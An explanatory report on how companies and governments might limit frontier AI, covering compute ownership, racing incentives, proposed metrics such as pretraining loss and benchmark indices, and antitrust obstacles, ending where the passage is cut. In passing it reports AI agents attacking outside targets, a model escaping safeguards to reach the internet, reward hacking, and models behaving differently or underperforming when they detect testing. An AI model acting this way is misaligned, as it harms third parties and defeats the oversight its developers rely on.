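# Coordinating limits on frontier AI computing and responses to AI emergencies, 2026 to 2030

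## Frontier AI, computing power and the case for coordination

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. In 2026 the best-equipped American frontier developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). All of them depend on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Because compute is physical and expensive, and a few owners hold most of it, people who want companies or governments to jointly limit AI development or stop a dangerous system often start with compute.

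Until recently, coordinating limits on frontier AI was a subject for research institutes. In September 2026 the heads of rival American developers publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast, and within two days the US president and the Chinese foreign ministry rebuffed them.

### From chips to models

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and engineers measure the compute used to train a model by counting the operations, or FLOP. This first stage of training is called pretraining, and further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and each request takes compute. Developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments, which are trial runs that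 help them work out how to build the next model.

Several stages of the AI chip supply chain depend on one or a few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the machines needed to print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory used with them. American companies do most of the chip design. Nvidia's chips supply most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, as does Huawei in China.

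Most of the finished chips go to a handful of very large data-centre companies, known as "hyperscalers". According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together own just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling amounts to the millions of chips needed to narrow the gap much.

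Companies that use AI chips do not always own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent, Google |
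| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's data centres |

OpenAI's computing power rose roughly seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, because its data centres' power draw grew from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts and newer chips do more work per watt. In 2025, about half of its compute went to research and training and the rest to serving users.

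Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so an agreement among them alone would leave most of it uncovered. Including the chips' owners would cover much more, but some of those owners compete with the developers they rent to. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and trains rival models on the rest.

### Why each keeps racing

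An example with invented numbers helps show why none of these companies simply slows down, even if the people who run them think the pace is dangerous. Companies A and B compete for a market worth 100, and each can either slow down or race. If both race, they split the market evenly but run a 30% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so each can expect 50 × 0.7 = 35. If both slow down, they still split the market evenly and the risk falls to 10%, so each can expect 45. If only one races, the risk is 20%, and without a disaster the racer gets 80 and its rival 20, so the racer can expect 64 and its rival 16.

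| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A 45, B 45 | A 16, B 64 |
| A races | A 64, B 16 | A 35, B 35 |

If B paces, A gets 64 by racing and only 45 by pacing. If B races, A gets 35 by racing and 16 by pacing. A does better by racing in both cases, and B reasons the same way. So both race and get 35 each, when they could have had 45 each by pacing, even though neither company is reckless or misinformed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone do not solve it, because a company that has promised to pace still gains by breaking its promise.

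An enforceable fine above 19 would make pacing the better choice, because with these numbers racing is worth 19 more than pacing whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the fine has to exceed 38.

The problem changes if the companies believe that racing is far more dangerous. Suppose the risk of disaster is 60% if one company races and 70% if both do. Racing against a rival that paces is then worth 32 to A, less than the 45 from pacing alongside it, so A no longer wants to cheat. But if A suspects that B is racing, A still does better to race (15 rather than 8). Companies in this position could manage without fines, but each would need a reliable way to see what the other is doing.

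Which of these describes the real industry is a matter of judgement. Its leaders now talk as if the danger were of the graver kind, but their spending fits the ordinary dilemma better. OpenAI, for example, committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its budget of the year before.

The same reasoning applies between states, but the remedies are weaker. No international court can fine the United States or China. Each government can hide military work more easily than a company can hide a product, and each risks losing security as well as sales.

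### The calls of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI if the need arises, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reported that the number of signatures was close to 1,400 by mid-September.

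The call to slow down in earnest came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a change of mind. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets during a test. A more capable swarm with the same faults, he feared, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Pacing, as he uses the word, does not mean halting training. It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

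1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access like that of an employee, the means to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

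The replies came the same day, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Early in the afternoon, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would take in embedded evaluators too, and said it need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

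Some official steps followed within weeks, including the US-China incident channel of 25 September and the voluntary White House Accord four days later. Each company has so far acted alone on the pace of development. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI held up the training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable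 ones.

Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei and Altman may well agree that something needs a limit, but so far Amodei wants to limit how fast AI advances and Altman how capable it becomes.

### For and against slowing down

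The case for pacing depends on what developers would do with the time. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", in his words, "gives up relatively little strategic advantage".

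Others want a full stop. Senator Bernie Sanders is pressing for a compulsory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They reason that nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, so building one more slowly would not help much. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits are large, and careful developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The disagreement depends largely on whether a year or two of research at a slower pace would justify confidence in safety, and nobody can show in advance that it would. A halt also has a practical advantage that its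 opponents tend to overlook, since inspectors can probably tell whether large training runs have stopped more easily than whether progress has slowed by the right amount.

President Donald Trump objects to any slowdown. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he said the United States leads China and that he wants to keep that lead, because "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, a former official in his administration, likewise warned that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts much of this argument, conceding that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead were nine months, they could delay by at most nine months before needing China's agreement.

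The size and value of the American lead are both disputed. China's 5% share of compute suggests a wide margin, but Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, note that by some measures Chinese models are just as capable as American ones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If a small lead would not decide much, the United States would lose little by slowing down. Trump's slogan rests on the assumption that a small lead would decide everything, but he offered no argument for that.

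The Chinese government did not take up the invitation. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The reaction is less surprising given that Amodei, in his essay, also called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, predicts that Beijing's position may well change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has already called for a faster build-up of a system to manage AI security risks.

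Other critics object to who is making the offer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere and that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that every part of the plan benefits it. For instance, the government would require all companies to run the tests that Anthropic already runs. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way, and thinks that monitoring fails without government enforcement. Sacks, who agrees with Karpf on little else, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves immediately. He said that if they didn't, it would show that the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate.

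The delays since then partly answer Sacks. The companies gave something up by delaying, but the delays are short, and each company set its own terms and can drop them. Karpf's point about enforcement is harder to answer, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. In the two-company example, even sincere companies race. Amodei asked in November for a law with speed limits and embedded evaluators, so the dispute is now more about who drafts the rules than about whether government should bind the developers.

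### Limits in ordinary times and action in an emergency

Limiting AI development in ordinary times is slow. The parties have to agree on a quantity, make the arrangement lawful and inspect one another for years, and they have time to argue for a month over a doubtful reading. In an emergency, they may have only hours. A system is already doing harm, or someone credibly warns that it soon will, and nobody yet knows how serious the situation is. The response then depends on what the parties settled beforehand: which events count as a trigger, who may order a halt, which data centres shut down and whom to call abroad. The racing problem also arises here, because a company that shuts down on a false alarm loses customers to rivals that kept running.

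Compute matters both for limiting frontier AI and for responding to emergencies, since models need chips to run as well as to train. But success at one does not ensure success at the other. Anthropic did not need anyone's consent to postpone a training run, and the postponement would do nothing about agents that had already escaped onto other companies' servers. An emergency shutdown could work perfectly and still leave every developer with the same reasons to race.

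## Choosing what to limit

An agreement to slow AI development has to cap some quantity, either outright or until a developer meets some safety condition. Ideally the quantity would track how dangerous a model is, developers would know it before they finished building the model, and outsiders could verify it independently. The main candidates in late 2026 are training compute, pretraining loss, scores on an index of benchmarks, and the share of AI research that AI itself does. All four have serious faults, and the heads of science at OpenAI and Anthropic have been arguing in public about which matter most.

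### Training compute

Of the four, only training compute appears in major AI laws. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. California counts later training as well as pretraining, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of these laws caps training compute, so a developer that accepts the duties may train as large a model as it likes.

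An auditor can calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the seconds they ran. An Nvidia H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so about 32,000 of them need 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Developers have to set the chips aside before they start, so they know the rough total in advance, and auditors can confirm it afterwards. Epoch AI counts these as advantages in a 2025 article written with authors from Google DeepMind, and adds that the totals can be compared across companies.

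But total training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's example is OpenAI's o1, which is probably GPT-4o trained further in step-by-step reasoning and given more computing time before it answers. The extra training likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, yet the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. The same compute spent on more pretraining would have changed very little.

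Developers can also keep the official total down without breaking the rules. In distillation, a small model learns by imitating a larger one, and regulators typically count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The EU counts compute used to generate artificial training data, but President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force, did not. A model also gains abilities after training when someone connects it to a web browser or coding tools, and no count of training compute can measure those gains.

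A disclosure on 4 December 2026 showed how far total training compute and capability have diverged. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure covers later training as well as pretraining. Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall below the threshold that California and New York set to identify frontier models.

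The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to the same post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. That matters in California, where one model above that threshold makes a company a frontier developer, although the duty to publish a report with each new model applies only to models above the threshold. The European threshold of 10²⁵ would also cover a model at, say, 5 × 10²⁵. But many of the Claude models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, and Anthropic has not given figures for each, so outsiders cannot tell how many exceeded 10²⁵.

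Kaplan expects the gap to widen. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ in a single training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. He still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial data and later training all use so much of it. If he is right, limiting all the compute a company uses for research would slow it far more than limiting any single run. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic has asked since June for a lower threshold of 10²⁵.

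### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Lowering the number would help only for a while, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take a sixth as much next year and 1/216 as much in three years.

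| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same capability | H100 chips needed to train it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

Such a model would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months. Regulators could cut the threshold sixfold every year to keep up, but by the third year the rule would apply to anyone with 150 chips, including many universities and start-ups. A treaty that relies on monitoring large data centres would have the same problem.

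The sixfold rate is an estimate. If it were threefold a year, the three-year figure would be 3.7 × 10²⁴, eight times higher. Some improvements also work only in very large training runs, so they help small developers less. But if AI systems are speeding up the research, the rate could well rise. Either way, a fixed number written into a statute is out of date within a year or two. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, the legislature decides whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The state's Department of Technology must make a recommendation by 1 January 2027 and review the definition every year after that.

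### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) for pretraining loss as a measure that developers could share. He wants to measure what training produces instead of what goes into it.

At each step in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. Its loss at that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it gave that token a probability of 90%, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a long text that the model has never seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to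 a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI has tracked this number privately since at least 2019. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that since GPT-3.5 the company has measured it on a sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then hardly changed for almost three years, except in GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. It fell steeply in 2026, and when it reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

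Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an independent evaluator. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. At the new rate, the company would get from there to 0.70 in two and a half months, compared with about a year and a half at the old rate.

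Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Loss has several advantages as a basis for such limits. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and it has stayed informative for years while one benchmark after another became too easy. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers know a model's loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and the training program rewards success, so a company could stop before it had a finished system.

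Pachocki also conceded that developers cannot easily compare their losses, that a given loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, that loss does not reflect progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that he did not say who would decide whether a developer had kept to the limit.

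The problem of comparison looks the easiest to solve. Each company tests on its own code and divides text into tokens in its own way, so a loss of 0.25 at one company and 0.75 at another may describe equally good models. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a common test set. Something close to this already exists for open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 of them on web pages, code and other text, corrected for the differences in tokens, and found similar results for all three kinds of text. This somewhat weakens the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that OpenAI's curve fell so steeply partly because its recent training concentrated on code. For closed models, the tester would need access to the unfinished model inside the company.

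### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan praised Pachocki for publishing the data and responded with Anthropic's curve. On Anthropic's scale, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, and stayed there until early 2025. It was 0.250 by April 2026, and an internal model reached 0.225 in November. Both companies' curves have steepened, but their loss values cannot be compared with each other.

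He called loss an excellent research tool and still "a far better metric for model capabilities" than total training compute, but he found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is visible in the two companies' own numbers. The last column below is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Capability index |
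|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

If OpenAI had accepted a pretraining loss limit of 0.89, it could not have built GPT-4.5 but could have built o3, which is far more capable. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which does not change the pretraining loss. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss usually puts a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

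Ivanov's data give a rough estimate of how much a limit on pretraining loss would still slow progress. Among open-weight models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. That is 52% of the usual speed, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%, so a limit on loss might at best halve the pace. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models. The data also come from a period without limits. Under a limit, companies would shift money and staff from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so the slowdown would probably be smaller.

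Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could make its loss look worse with little harm to its business, because customers pay for the finished product and never see the loss. A company could change how it winds down pretraining, add a second training goal, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data, and the model might be just as strong after reinforcement learning. In an extreme case from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company whose loss got worse after it changed its training method for ordinary reasons.

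They think auditors could cope by reading the training code and briefly retraining the model to bring out any hidden ability. They also expect the parties to notice flagrant cheating and amend the standard. That seems reasonable, provided the auditors have access to the code and the model. The curves OpenAI and Anthropic have published so far are weak evidence of how either would behave under a limit, because neither company yet has a reason to look worse than it is.

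The last drawback concerns safety. Kaplan argues that if an agreement limits only pretraining, developers will train smaller base models harder with reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and if a task's reward is badly designed, intensive training teaches the model to maximise that reward instead of doing the task as intended. He compared four recent Claude models that had gone through the same later training. Scores for bad behaviour in automated tests fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

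This evidence is weak, as Kaplan says. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, agrees that heavier reinforcement learning makes alignment worse, but thinks Kaplan takes his test scores too literally. Stronger pretraining also has a danger. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which gives human overseers less to read. Kaplan responds that the AI systems that monitor other models will improve along with them. They may, but nobody has shown that they will improve fast enough.

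Larsen and colleagues worry instead that, under a limit on loss, companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit ended or one company broke it, capabilities could quickly jump towards where they would have been without it. Somebody outside the agreement could also get the unused methods through theft or a leak. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. Most ways of slowing AI down let unused progress build up like this, and Larsen and colleagues still favour Pachocki's proposal because the delay gives safety researchers time they would not otherwise have. They add that companies might lift the limit gradually rather than all at once.

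### Benchmark indices

Kaplan would rather judge the finished model. Single benchmarks are poor candidates for a limit because models go from failing them to nearly perfect scores within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many of them, using a method that Ho and colleagues developed. It assumes that each model has a capability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s, and then finds the values that best fit all known results with the formula

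expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because every benchmark is on the same scale, analysts can compare models that have no benchmark in common and replace old benchmarks with harder ones. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been rising by 16.6 points a year.

Anyone with access to a released model can check its score. Unreleased models are harder to check and matter more, because the best internal models at both companies are well ahead of the public ones. A company could lower its score by making its product worse, but it would lose customers. It could also lie about the results, but auditors would have a good chance of catching the lie. An easier way is to test the model with fewer tools or less thinking time than the company's own researchers give it. Anthropic has already scored models under different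 conditions, testing its own in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's as the public gets them. A model might also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

The index's bigger weakness is that a company can only measure it once a model is largely finished, and by then the company's staff can use the model and spies can steal it. The index is therefore better suited to deciding when a company may use a model than whether it may train one.

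The index also cannot show why a model improved. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series by a pseudonymous writer begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same technique later, though many people took the change as a sign that AI was accelerating AI research. An agreement that treated a sudden rise in the index as proof of recursive self-improvement could easily lead to false alarms.

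Kaplan's counterproposal would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. Embedded evaluators would check the results on unreleased models. A company would find it much harder to fake all of these at once. But Kaplan gives no number at which a developer would have to stop. The parties would also have to settle what happens when the measures disagree, as loss and the index did for GPT-4.5 and o3. Developers will complain of false alarms if they have to stop after crossing any one limit, but if they only have to stop after crossing all of them, a developer could keep going by faking whichever measure is easiest to fake.

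### How much of the research AI does

Recursive self-improvement is the danger that worries both companies most, but it is hard to limit directly because nobody agrees on how to measure it. In the comments on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026), one reader objected that recursive self-improvement has no human oversight by definition, and another replied that by some definitions it has already begun. Pachocki describes something in between. He says OpenAI's models do not yet come up with the main ideas or drive a research programme, but they help turn an idea into something that works by suggesting steps the human researchers had not seen.

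The share of work that AI does is also misleading. If a project takes people 100 days, and AI does 90% of it almost instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed, the project takes 10 days, a tenfold speedup. At 95% the speedup is twentyfold, and at 99% it is a hundredfold. The last few percentage points matter most, and they are the hardest to measure, because they depend on whether a human who approves an AI system's plan is exercising judgement or just clicking a button. Only people inside a company could hope to check this, using computer logs and staff interviews, and a company could easily keep the human share high on paper.

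Amodei avoids having to measure the share by limiting when a company may use its newest model. His November essay proposes a law that would require developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make compulsory a practice Anthropic already follows, which is to wait before using a new frontier model in AI research. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026), compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment. Anthropic's wait could become longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

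The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and six of the 60 to 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would total a year to 18 months.

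Anthropic's own pace supports Häggström on the two-week wait. Its charts show new internal models in August, September and November 2026, one every month or two. A two-week wait would take up only part of that interval, so the newest model could still help with the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would usually be longer than the interval, so researchers would usually be working with a model at least one generation old, which would slow them significantly.

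Both versions still require somebody to decide which models advance the frontier, which brings back the problems with loss and indices. The wait applies only to capabilities research, so somebody must also distinguish that from safety research, and much work on making models more reliable is both. A company could also continue its capabilities research with a model just below the frontier.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a different rule: a company may use a model for its own AI research only once the model is public. Anthropic's November model is seven points ahead of anything the company sells, and under this rule Anthropic could not use it to work on the next model until customers had it too. Outsiders could then test any model used for the research, and no company could pull far ahead in secret. The rule also needs no index, because everyone can see whether a model is on sale.

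Mowshowitz understands the aim but fears that "the incentives would be too perverse". A company in a hurry would have a reason to release its model before finishing the safety tests. If the model were good at breaking into computers, the company could not study how to improve on it without also selling it to the public. Amodei's wait instead gives the company time to test a model before using it for research. Patel's rule would also need a definition of "public", or a company could comply by offering its model to a dozen customers at an absurd price. Only someone inside the company could confirm that it was not using an unreleased model.

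### What the companies have agreed

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both want to prevent runaway self-improvement, have promised to take in embedded evaluators, and have published loss curves that rivals could learn from. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field would agree on common limits. Kaplan wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures, and Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, according to the Japanese site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The White House Accord also commits its signatories to set safety standards and best practices, which Altman thinks could include using perplexity.

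OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed on a limit, and neither has committed to a number. They also have not agreed on what Pachocki's proposed milestone for crossing a limit would consist of. They have no common test set, and each company still scores itself. The Rupture Brief observes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan wants embedded evaluators to check the figures. Google, which has more compute than either company, faces calls to publish its own curve. Even if all three wanted a common cap, they would need to know that competitors may lawfully agree on one.

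A limit would have to be set soon to cover the next generation of models. Anthropic could begin its postponed pretraining run in January 2027, and if OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate, it will reach 0.70 in about February.

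## Making an agreement between companies lawful

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to a common cap on training, their customers could sue them and might well win. Competition (antitrust) law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint limit on AI development would be such an agreement. Courts are more lenient towards some other kinds of safety cooperation. Even a cap can be lawful if the US government formally takes part, but the Trump administration has shown no wish to do so.

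### How US law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department can prosecute offenders, and customers can sue for three times what they lost, known as treble damages. In an invented example, 20 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court finds that an unlawful slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5% less. Each subscriber has lost $12, for a total of $240 million, so the companies owe $720 million. The subscribers could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies.

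A plaintiff must prove that the companies made an agreement. Rivals that each slow down for their own reasons do not break section 1, even if they all do it in the same month. Courts usually judge an agreement under the "rule of reason", which weighs its effects. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. But a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them automatically, whatever the companies' reasons.

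A joint pause closely resembles a limit on output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) observes that it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that saw it that way would not consider whether the danger that prompted the pause was real.

The rule of reason might not protect the companies either. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, arguing that bidding on price would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 without deciding whether the danger existed. Under the rule of reason judges consider only effects on competition, and the society was arguing that competition itself did harm, which the Court called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of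 the Sherman Act". Anyone who thinks an industry needs an exception has to ask Congress. The Court said much the same in 2021, when it refused to treat the NCAA, the college sports association, more gently because of its social aims. An AI company could therefore lose even if it persuaded a judge that an unchecked race might kill people.

Felstead thinks that courts might treat a monitored pause more leniently, because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. The companies could add that judges treat a practice as automatically illegal only when they know it well, and no court has examined an AI pause. That argument might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but the companies would then have to show that their agreement benefits competition. They could say that customers buy more AI when they trust it. This argument works fairly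 well for a shared safety test but badly for a cap, because a cap mainly benefits people who are not customers.

### The European test

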